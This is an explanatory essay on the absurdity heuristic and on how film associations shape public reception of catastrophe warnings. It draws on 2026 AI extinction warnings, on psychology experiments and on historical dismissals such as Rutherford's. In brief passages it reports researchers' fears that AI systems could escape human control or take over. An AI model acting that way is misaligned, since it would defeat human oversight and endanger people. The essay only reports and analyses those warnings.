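# The absurdity heuristic and science-fiction associations in warnings about catastrophic risk

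## What the absurdity heuristic is

The absurdity heuristic is the mental shortcut of treating a claim as false or impossible because it is very different from what one considers normal. Like other heuristics, it usually gives good enough answers but fails in predictable ways. People use it constantly and mostly benefit, since most claims that sound absurd are false. It works less well for warnings about catastrophes, because a disaster that has never happened is unlike anything the audience has experienced, and the most similar thing they can think of is often a film.

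On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, posted on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that it could do so before the decade ends. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of more than 150 million views for the post within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that works on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent.

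Comparisons with the *Terminator* films, in which an AI wages war on humanity, followed at once. Steven Greenhut, a columnist at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, answered Coxon in *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), joking that people "steeped in dystopian movies" might now be thinking about a bunker. When senators blocked a bill to require an off switch for AI systems, the conservative site RedState ran the headline *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (Lower, 2026). Lower reported that Republican leaders called the fears a political hoax. Coxon made the comparison too, saying in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*. He accepted the resemblance and stood by his warning, while Greenhut used it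 to tell readers to calm down, so a mention of the film does not by itself show what the speaker believes.

### Representativeness and its mirror image

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed the absurdity heuristic in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). He described it as the mirror image of representativeness, a mental shortcut that psychologists already knew well.

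Representativeness is judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. The best-known demonstration is by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and Yudkowsky (2006) summarises it in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*. They described a woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy and took part in protests as a student. Of 88 undergraduates, 89 percent thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. More generally, P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any two statements A and B. The students judged the longer description more probable because it resembled Linda more closely.

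People made the error even with money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students a bet on 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each student picked a sequence of colors and won $25 if it appeared in the rolls. Sixty-five percent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence is the shorter one with an extra green in front, so it can't appear without the shorter one appearing too. The extra green made the sequence look more like the output of a mostly green die.

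Yudkowsky proposed that the same process also works in reverse, so that the less something resembles what people expect from a source, the less likely they think the source is to produce it. His examples are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing uphill, the dead coming back to life, and machines thinking. He put the idea forward tentatively ("if there is an absurdity heuristic") and cited no experiment that isolates it, so it has less experimental support than the Linda result.

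Yudkowsky also suspected that people react more strongly to absurdity when something depends on it. Someone who reports seeing a little blue man in the street is odd. Someone who plans to jump off a cliff because a little blue man will catch them is alarming, and someone who wants your wallet in exchange for the little blue man's pot of gold is probably a thief. He was thinking of forecasts of future technology, which in his experience people called absurd with unusual force. Warnings of catastrophe seem even more exposed to this reaction than forecasts, since they nearly always come with a request for money or restraint, and a wary listener may suspect a scam.

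The shortcut is usually useful. Yudkowsky, crediting the point to the economist Robin Hanson, noted that people who assume an object will not fall upward are rarely wrong, though a helium balloon is an exception. He therefore used "absurdity heuristic" for the shortcut and "absurdity bias" for the error of applying it where it is unreliable, for instance where a known physical law already implies a different answer. Scott Alexander quoted the passage in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, adding "useful" before the heuristic and "bad" before the bias. His own example of the bias is a man who hears about evolution, is sure that monkeys cannot turn into humans, and concludes that he need not think about it further. The web forum LessWrong likewise describes the heuristic as normally very useful for detecting nonsense.

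A reader commenting on the 2007 essay pointed out that "absurd" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that a claim looks implausible on its surface, or that its probability is tiny, below one in a hundred or one in a thousand. A person can reasonably count surface implausibility as some evidence against a claim, but concluding that its probability is below one in a thousand takes further argument.

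### Availability

A film also affects judgment through availability, which is judging how likely something is by how easily examples or images come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether more English words begin with R or have R as their third letter. Most people chose the first letter, because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park", but R is more common as the third letter. The same shortcut distorts estimates of danger. In a study reported in Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter, people wrongly judged that homicide kills more Americans than diabetes does. In a follow-up, such errors correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with selective coverage in two newspapers.

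The two shortcuts can have opposite effects when a warning sounds like a film. The film supplies a ready image, which should make the event seem more likely. Yudkowsky observed that journalists recalled *Terminator* almost as if it were a historical precedent. But the warning also resembles a typical invented story more than a typical news report, so a listener who judges by resemblance will find it less believable. Reasoning alone cannot establish which effect is stronger.

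### Four reactions to a strange warning

People who wave away a warning may be doing quite different things, and the replies to Coxon contain most of them.

Some listeners think that the event cannot happen. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Such a statement may come from the absurdity heuristic or from a long argument, and its tone is a poor guide to which. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", which sounds like the absurdity heuristic. Yet *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) goes on to argue that even if machines became superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, and also wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how this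 would lead to the death of every human being. Marcus had never seen anyone do that well. To answer this kind of disbelief, the person giving the warning has to lay out the causal steps with the evidence for each, and may be unable to do so.

A listener who says "That is from a film" is objecting to where the idea seems to come from. The listener makes a science-fiction association, a link between a real claim and films, novels or stock images with a similar plot, and treats the claim as entertainment. More causal detail may do little to persuade such a listener, and vivid detail could make the claim less convincing because it sounds even more like a script. A speaker can try to avoid the association by describing the danger without robots, or can admit the resemblance and explain where the real claim differs from the plot.

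Embarrassment can keep people from voicing a claim even when they don't doubt it. At a White House briefing in late March 2023, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy read out Yudkowsky's prediction that without a halt to AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". The transcript in Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* marks laughter straight after those words. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, laughed and replied that Doocy's delivery was "quite something", as quoted in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. People may have been laughing at Doocy more than at the prediction, but anyone there who took it seriously had just learned that they would risk being laughed at for saying so.

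Coxon described the same pressure inside the companies. In the post that Marcus reproduces, he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press so as "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that a senior Democrat on one congressional committee said people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. If Coxon is right about his former colleagues, more evidence would not make them speak more openly, since they already believe the warning. It would help to make speaking less socially risky, for example by having a respected colleague go first, giving the subject a sober name, or creating an office whose job includes asking about it.

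Other listeners consider a different problem more important. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that President Trump, asked whether he worried about extinction, said "No, I don't have any" concerns, but that he did worry the United States might lose the AI race to China. From the left, Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, argues that talk of extinction distracts from damage AI is already doing. Answering an objection about priorities requires weighing what the precaution would cost, what it would displace, and whether it would also help against the harms the listener puts first.

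People often mix these objections. Trump denied the danger and ranked something else above it in the same answer, and Seymour's essay, which appeared under a still from *Terminator 2*, also treats extinction as a fantasy. One way to separate the objections is to ask the sceptic to suppose that the chance were 10 percent. If they would then want action, they were objecting to the probability. If they would still put other problems first, they have a different or additional objection, and a better argument about mechanisms would not persuade them.

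Several Republican senators instead doubted the motive behind the warnings. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "rent-seeking by giant companies", an attempt to get the government to shut out competitors. Rick Scott said much the same in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). This suspicion has little to do with absurdity, since an ordinary claim from an interested party would provoke it too. Answering it takes a speaker with nothing to gain. Coxon seems to have understood this, since he pointed out that he had left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares.

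### Probability, concern and priority

Researchers who test whether a warning works measure at least three outcomes. Perceived probability is how likely a person thinks an event is, usually stated as a percentage or as odds over a given period. Concern is how worried the person says they are, whatever probability they give. Priority is where they rank the problem among others that need attention or money.

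These can diverge, as an invented example shows. An engineer gives a talk to the residents of a town below an old dam, and a researcher surveys them before and after. The engineer explains that inspectors check the dam every month, which reassures people that a failure is unlikely. The engineer then shows a map of the streets that water would reach within twenty minutes, which frightens them. Finally, the engineer gives the price of a full repair, which would use up the money for the new school.

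| Average answer | Before the talk | After the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the dam fails within 50 years | 10% | 4% |
| Worry, from 0 to 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Rank among eight problems facing the town | 5th | 7th |

A researcher who asked only about worry would report that the message succeeded, but one who asked only about probability would report a backfire, meaning that the message moved its audience away from the belief it was meant to promote. However, the residents may have learned something true about the dam.

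Experiments on willingness to pay show that demand for action can rise much less than the size of a risk. In one that Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter describes, researchers told people that chlorinated drinking water caused either 0.004 or 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The stated risk rose about 600-fold, but the amount people would pay to remove it rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. In another experiment, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds and $88 to save 200,000. A message that raises someone's estimate of a danger may therefore add very little to what they would give up to prevent it.

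People can also support action on a risk while doubting the predictions about it. The senior Democrat who complained to Solender about extreme predictions said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", but supported a special congressional committee on AI, partly because it would spare the lawmaker's own staff the work of learning the subject.

### The four risks

Most of the evidence on how people receive such warnings comes from warnings about four dangers. One is an asteroid impact, in which a large rock from space hits the Earth. An asteroid several kilometres wide could darken the sky and ruin harvests across the world. Once astronomers have found an asteroid, they can calculate its path years in advance.

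Abrupt climate change happens when warming pushes part of the climate system past a tipping point, a threshold beyond which the change is large and hard to reverse. The collapse of an ice sheet or a major ocean current would be an example.

A pandemic is an outbreak of infectious disease that spreads across much of the world. It may begin with a virus that jumps from animals to people, or with a laboratory accident or deliberate release.

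Coxon and Hubinger worry that people will build AI systems more capable than humans and lose control of them. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". At worst, this would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Most adults remember a pandemic, but they have seen machines take over only in films.

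## How people judge events that have never happened

People can judge a flood warning by how high the river rose last time, but when nothing like an event has ever happened, they have to judge it in other ways. They try to picture it, compare it with cases they know, look for a way it could happen, and then call it possible, unlikely or impossible. Psychologists have mostly studied these steps separately and with everyday events, so the order here is only a convenient way to arrange the findings, and people may skip a step or go back. The findings conflict when applied to a warning that resembles a film.

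### Picturing the event

People tend to think an outcome more likely after they have imagined it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record.

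Carroll attributed the result to availability, since imagining an outcome makes it easier to bring to mind. If so, trying to imagine something that is hard to picture should make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of a 1985 study), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this by describing a disease to students. One version had familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle aches, while the other included an inflamed liver, which few people can picture. Students who imagined the easy version thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who struggled to imagine the hard version thought it less likely.

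A speaker who asks an audience to picture a danger may make it seem less likely if the audience tries and fails. That could easily happen with a slowing ocean current or a computer system that pursues the wrong goal.

Imagining an event can also affect what people do. Sherman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which homeowners who had imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. However, cable television is a pleasant purchase, and the effect may not extend to burdensome precautions.

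Popular films return to the same few disasters, so it matters whether imagining an event repeatedly makes it seem more plausible than imagining it once. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, asked 30 Boston University students to list people, places and objects from their own lives. The researchers combined these at random, and the students imagined a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral encounter for each combination. On the last day, the students imagined half the encounters once and the other half four times, then rated how plausible each was from 1 to 5. Unpleasant encounters were rated 2.27 after one imagining and 2.77 after four, and pleasant ones 2.47 and 2.81. Ratings of neutral encounters barely changed. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report the largest increases in emotional arousal (correlation of 0.59) and in ease of imagining (0.42).

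After imagining the encounters once, the students found the unpleasant ones less plausible than the neutral ones. Imagining them four times removed this difference. In a later brain-imaging study, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, people also gave higher plausibility ratings to events they had imagined more often (2.93 against 2.60).

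These results are weak evidence about catastrophes, because the students imagined meeting people they knew in places they had been. Szpunar and Schacter also asked about plausibility instead of likelihood, because they feared that likelihood ratings for such specific events would all be near the bottom of the scale. Their numbers therefore don't show how far repeated imagining would raise a stated probability.

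Researchers have since used imagination to teach people about a real danger. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes work that paired facts about the pandemic with imagined consequences. In one 2021 study, imagining a personalised scenario raised the perceived risk of viral transmission for older adults in particular. By then people had plenty of experience to draw on when imagining the scenario, which they would not have for a new kind of catastrophe.

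### Comparing it with known cases

Past experience can also limit what people take seriously. Yudkowsky cites research by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". They treated the largest flood they remembered as the largest worth worrying about. Dams and levees made this worse. They stopped the frequent small floods, so people took fewer precautions, and the floods that still came did so much more damage that the average yearly loss went up. Yudkowsky concludes that people do not extrapolate from small hazards to large ones, and that they may underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened.

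The clearest experiments on unfamiliar events are with children. In 2007, Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children whether various things could happen in real life. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research that followed, reports that 4- to 6-year-olds mostly said a person could not have a pet zebra, grow a beard down to their toes or drink onion juice. Eight-year-olds accepted more of these events but still far fewer than adults, who accepted them about as readily as they accepted that a person could wash a car. The children understood the question, since they agreed that a person could eat an apple and denied that anyone could walk through a brick wall. Many research groups have replicated the result, including with children in China and Iran.

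When the children saw a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally understood that a person might draw the red marble, so they were not rejecting everything with a low probability. They could see every possible outcome in that task, but nobody had shown them a list of all the drinks a person might make. Someone who hears about a new kind of catastrophe has no such list either.

One explanation is that children judge whether an event could happen by searching their memory for something similar, and say no if they find nothing. Goulding and Friedman tested this in *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events* by telling 120 children aged 4 to 6 either an ordinary or an improbable fact before asking about a related improbable event. Learning of a similar event made the children more willing to accept the new one. In an example from the review, children who heard about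 a person with a pet elephant were more likely to agree that someone could have a pet zebra. In *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, Pabla and colleagues (2025) found that children gave much the same answers when asked whether an event could happen and whether it ever had. They were slightly more willing to say that a person could have a pet peacock than that anyone had ever had one.

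Adults seem to rely on precedent too. Goulding and colleagues report that adults are more likely to judge an event possible when they think it is similar to things that have already happened. Most people accept that someone could live to 120 but not to 200, though few could name a biological fact that rules out 200. They have heard of people who lived somewhat past 100 but of nobody who came close to 200.

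This research is probably the closest thing to experimental evidence for the absurdity heuristic, which Yudkowsky proposed without any, but it supports the heuristic only partly. Adults accept that pickle-flavoured ice cream is possible even if they have never heard of it, so they do not call something impossible just because it is unlike their past experience. The results for adults are also correlational, so people may see an event as similar to known cases because they already think it possible.

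### Looking for a way it could happen

Shtulman and Carey proposed instead that young children try to think of circumstances that would bring an event about, and call it impossible when they can't think of any. Adults may look for something that would prevent the event, and accept it as possible if they find nothing. A person giving a warning therefore has to explain to the first kind of listener how the event could happen, and rebut the obstacles that the second kind proposes.

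Explaining how a strange event could happen does little by itself to convince children that it is possible. When researchers explained how a juicer works, with apples as the example, children were no more willing to accept that a person could drink cauliflower juice. They were more willing when the example was pickle juice, because they had heard of another strange juice. The explanation and the pickle juice example together worked better than the example alone. In another experiment, 6- and 7-year-olds explained how someone might have got a pet peacock (from a pet shop, for instance) but still denied that it could happen. Carroll found something similar in adults. Students who explained the imagined election or season did not differ in their predictions from students who only imagined it.

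Adults' probability estimates do change when the scenario includes a cause. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman gave 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, short forecasts for the following year. Some estimated the probability of an outcome alone, and others estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The researchers did the same with 245 students in Canada. The table gives geometric means, which are less distorted by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

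| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (forecasters) | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Oil consumption falls by 30 percent (forecasters) | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

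This is the conjunction fallacy, the error that people made about Linda the bank teller. An earthquake and a flood cannot be more probable than a flood from any cause, but mentioning the earthquake gives people a possible cause they might not have considered. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from how likely a flood would be after an earthquake, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of the chance that both occur.

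Tversky and Kahneman also found limits to this effect. In their experiments, an added cause tended to raise the judged probability of an act when it explained the act well, seemed fairly likely on its own, and did not come to mind at once. People rarely rated a combined description as more likely than one of its parts when the parts clashed, as with a man who is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby. Details added to a warning can fail these conditions. For example, a listener who finds robot armies ridiculous will not think a takeover more likely because the speaker mentions them.

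How often people commit the fallacy also depends on the wording of the question and on the story. When students were asked for percentages, 65 percent of them gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25 percent made the error, and 11 percent did when they first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Later researchers who repeated the original Linda problem found the error again, but probably failed to reproduce it with a second invented character, James.

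### Settling on an answer

Children and adults take longer to judge improbable events than ordinary or impossible ones. Samuel Ronfard and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people start with a quick intuition and think further only if they feel unsure. On this account, young children judge strange events impossible because they know few ways such events could happen and few similar cases, and because they are poor at noticing their own uncertainty. Children who do well on trick questions such as "What do cows drink?", where the tempting answer is milk, are also better at distinguishing improbable things, such as garlic-flavoured ice cream, from impossible ones, such as lava-flavoured ice cream.

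Goulding and colleagues point out a problem with this account, which is that children gain knowledge and get better at reflecting at about the same age. A child who knows nothing about a mechanism may also feel certain that the event is impossible, in which case being able to notice uncertainty would not help. The same applies to an adult who immediately dismisses a technical warning. Telling that person to think harder may achieve little unless they also learn something.

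Adults who have to answer quickly do not become more likely to call improbable events impossible, so an adult who dismisses such an event is not simply reasoning like a young child. Time pressure does make adults more likely to call immoral acts impossible, as young children often do. This suggests that people can mistake a feeling that something should not happen for a belief that it cannot. It is unclear whether this happens with warnings about mass death, because the experiments concerned individual misdeeds.

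Very young children may also understand more than their answers imply. In *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, Stahl and Feigenson (2024) compared how 335 two- and three-year-olds learned after seeing nearly identical improbable and impossible events, and found that the children did distinguish between the two. People who say "That can't happen" may sometimes be making a finer judgment than their words convey, which is one reason to ask them for a probability as well as a yes or no.

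### Detailed stories about catastrophes

Yudkowsky worried in his 2006 chapter that, for the same reason, people believe detailed stories about catastrophes too readily. In his example, researchers asked business students who were about to travel to Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average the students offered $17.19 to cover only the flight home, $13.90 for the flights both ways, and $7.44 for the entire trip. They offered the most for the narrowest policy, apparently because an attack on one particular flight is easier to picture.

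A vivid warning may persuade people, including those in government, to take the wrong action. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism while taking resources away from emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

People also overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several separate events will. If seven independent steps each have a 90 percent chance, the chance that all seven occur is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. If seven independent dangers each have a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent. Human extinction is a risk of the second kind, since any one of several causes would be enough. A speaker tells a better story by describing a single cause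 in detail, but the honest claim is often that something on a long list may go wrong.

The argument applies to reassurance too. Someone who says a danger is under control because of five safeguards, all of which must work, is also telling a detailed story. Each added safeguard may make the story more comforting to listeners, even though it lowers the chance that all of them will work.

Leaving out the detail also causes problems. Pendleton, Pritchard and colleagues (2026), in *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, argue that banks and governments often fail to act on climate models because their staff cannot turn the numbers into a sequence of events they can think through. Familiar futures then get more influence than the evidence justifies. They recommend presenting several alternative scenes side by side, with concrete details and timelines, and marking the invented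 details as invented. The paper does not test this framework, but the advice answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because an audience that sees several routes to the same disaster is less likely to mistake one of them for the claim itself.

### What a familiar film should do to a warning

A film gives people a ready image of a danger, which should make the danger seem more likely, while the lack of any real precedent should make it seem less likely. None of the experiments on imagining events or judging what is possible used a warning of catastrophe, so the predictions below extend each account beyond the cases tested.

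| Account | Predicted effect of the film on belief in the warning | What should change the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of picturing | Raises it | The effect reverses if the real danger remains hard to picture |
| Comparison with precedents | Little or none, unless people remember the film as if it were a real case | A similar event that really happened should help more |
| Search for a cause | Raises it if the plot's causes seem credible, lowers it if they seem silly | A more credible route to the same disaster should help |
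| Absurdity heuristic | Lowers it, because the warning sounds like fiction | More film-like detail should make it worse |

Evidence from children suggests that how easily people can picture an event doesn't fully explain whether they think it could happen. In a study that Goulding and colleagues review, 6- to 8-year-olds could often picture improbable events, such as a person making onion juice, but still denied that these events could happen. A film may likewise give an adult a clear image of a machine uprising without giving them any reason to think one could happen.

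In the conjunction experiments, adding a cause made an event seem more likely when people had not already thought of that cause. Almost everyone who hears about dangerous AI thinks of killer robots unprompted, so a speaker who mentions a film plot about them adds nothing new. An unfamiliar but believable cause should raise people's estimates more.

Yudkowsky thought that films could still lead people to believe what they show, because people confuse the sources of what they remember. He based this partly on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just considered. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune spin and then estimate what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median answer was 25 percent when the wheel had stopped at 15, and 45 percent when it had stopped at 65. Yudkowsky argued that if a number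 people know to be random can have this effect, an entire film should have a larger one, even on viewers who know it is fiction. That is a guess from a very different task, since the wheel gave people no reason to find an answer ridiculous, as a film might.

Whether a story works as a precedent may depend on whether people believe it. Religious children were more likely than secular children to think that a character in an unfamiliar story was real when the plot resembled scripture, for example when a man parted mountains with a walking stick to escape his enemies. Goulding and colleagues suggest that the religious children may have known of a precedent, Moses parting the Red Sea. The two groups did not differ when the stories were less like religious ones. By the same reasoning, a film that everyone knows is fiction should be a weak precedent for a warning.

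The accounts may also describe different judgments. Carroll asked which outcome students expected, Szpunar and Schacter asked how plausible an event seemed, and Shtulman and Carey asked whether it could happen at all. A film could make a machine takeover feel more plausible to someone who already thinks it possible but have no effect on someone who has ruled it out. To test this, a researcher would have to give people the same warning with and without the resemblance to a film, and ask both whether the event could happen and how likely it is.

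## When it is reasonable to dismiss a strange claim

Most absurd-sounding claims are false and nobody has time to check them all, so it is usually reasonable to dismiss them without checking. On some subjects, people who do this will even do better than people who listen to the arguments.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends this kind of dismissal in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). When he was young, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe authors, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky and contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history and should believe the professors. If false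 arguments in a field sound as convincing to someone as true ones, a convincing argument gives them no reason to change their mind.

Alexander thinks most people are in this position on many subjects, and that refusing to believe anything "weird" protects them from swindlers and demagogues. But he notes that only people who lack this defence can discover that something basic is wrong and publicise it until others take it seriously. A listener can therefore dismiss strange warnings more safely if somebody else is checking them.

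The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *Epistemics* that people who make extraordinary claims must provide extraordinary evidence. He applies this standard to an argument about UFOs by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson guessed that at least a thousand reported sightings were both dramatic and hard to explain, and he gave substantial weight to the idea that secret groups, on Earth or beyond it, had built amazing devices. Thorstad replied that Hanson had hardly argued against the usual explanation that the witnesses made mistakes, which people accept for ghosts and Bigfoot. Thorstad also considers it an extraordinary claim that humanity faces a very high existential risk, and says that showing a catastrophe to be physically possible is not enough to support it.

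A rule that is nearly always right can still be useless to someone whose job is to catch the exceptions. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Alexander's parable of a security guard at a pillow shop who sometimes hears a noise, which always turns out to be the wind. If the guard stops getting up to look, he will almost never be wrong, but the shop will have no reason to employ him. The same is true of an official who is employed to assess unlikely disasters and dismisses every warning.

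### Where the shortcut misleads

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky described three circumstances in which the shortcut produces errors. One, already mentioned, is when people overlook a known law that answers the question. In 1913 prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly because his company had told investors that the human voice would cross the Atlantic within a few years. Engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris in 1915.

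People may also ignore abstract evidence, such as statistics, when its conclusion sounds silly. Yudkowsky's example is that people reject research that found no net effect from extra spending on medicine, because they know that medicine cures. This example is weak because economists dispute the finding and a listener could have good reasons to reject it.

In the remaining circumstance, the world changes too much for present appearances to be a guide. Yudkowsky thinks this applies to most forecasts that look fifty years ahead. He argued that there are still limits on what can happen, since no event of the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew in 1850. A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists saved the law by counting mass as a form of energy.

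Yudkowsky also claimed that over the last few centuries, people who cried "Absurd!" predicted the future worse than if they had said "I don't know". Another commenter doubted this, and some arithmetic with invented numbers supports the doubt. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to every yes-or-no prediction that sounds absurd, and one in ten comes true. A standard way to grade forecasts is to multiply the probabilities the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Over ten predictions, this person scores 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.009. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" every time scores 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, which is worse. Someone who says 10 percent every time scores about 0.039, which is better than both. Dismissing claims at 1 percent does worse than fifty-fifty only if more than about 15 percent of them come true.

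### Meteorites, atomic power and grey goo

For much of the eighteenth century, many European scientists did not believe that stones fell from the sky. Most of the witnesses were country people, and their reports sounded like old tales of showers of blood or frogs. After a stone fell at Lucé in France in 1768, three members of the Academy of Sciences, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, examined it and decided that lightning had struck an ordinary rock. The German physicist Ernst Chladni argued in 1794 that such stones came from space. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard found nickel in stones that had fallen in several places far apart. In April 1803, some 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot questioned witnesses across the district and mapped where the stones lay, and his report convinced most of the remaining doubters in France.

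People who doubted that stones fell from the sky had some excuse, since they knew of no source for the stones and had good reason to distrust tales of strange showers. But they gave too little weight to similar reports from people who could not have copied one another. Biot's evidence was strong because so many witnesses and matching stones would be very hard to explain if nothing had fallen.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made what is probably the best-known mistaken dismissal. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Less than twelve years later the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities. But *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, points out that Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons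 from an accelerator, which is a hopeless way to produce energy. If he made a mistake, it was to generalise from that method to all others.

Rutherford may not have believed what he said. The same post quotes the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the atom's energy and discouraged the idea because he dreaded the weapon it could lead to. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would release this energy before they had learned to live in peace.

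Rutherford had once made a strange claim himself. In about 1901 he and the chemist Frederick Soddy found that the element thorium was turning into something else. Soddy recalled some fifty years later that Rutherford had begged him not to call it transmutation, in case people took them for alchemists. Campbell, in *Quotes By and About Rutherford*, warns that the exact words may be unreliable but thinks Rutherford's caution was wise. In 1783 James Price, a Fellow of the Royal Society, had claimed to turn mercury into gold, and he poisoned himself when investigators found a false bottom in his crucible.

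Leo Szilard, a physicist who had fled Berlin for London, read about the moonshine speech in a newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (1968), Szilard says he thought of a chain reaction while crossing Southampton Row. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, these could split further atoms, and so on. (BBC's *A Point of View* notes that he told two versions of the story, so the date is uncertain.) The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. Szilard wanted to test a large mass of beryllium, an expensive metal. He suspected that it could sustain a chain reaction because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. Beryllium cannot do so, and the test would have failed. A sceptic who looked only at this proposal would have been right to reject it, but wrong to conclude that the general idea was absurd.

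Sceptics of the "grey goo" scenario have been right so far. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines able to copy themselves might escape control and consume the living world. The computer scientist Bill Joy brought the danger to a wide audience in *Wired* magazine in 2000, and Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002) used a similar idea. Some prominent chemists replied that such machines could not work. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so an accident was unlikely, though someone might still build such machines on purpose. People who dismissed grey goo because it sounded like science fiction came to much the same conclusion about an accident, but the engineering argument was a better reason for it.

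These cases do not show how often absurd-sounding claims come true, because books and speeches repeat the stories of mocked inventors who succeeded, while most of those who failed are forgotten. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made this point about any list of things that once looked absurd and then happened, and recalled a list of predictions written in 1900 for the twentieth century, perhaps half of which had been about right. Another commenter quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

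People may also remember a warning as a false alarm when heeding it prevented the disaster. No historical record can include a warning of human extinction that came true. To find out how often strange claims come true, a researcher would have to collect them before knowing the outcomes and include the ones that nobody remembers.

### Deciding when to stop checking

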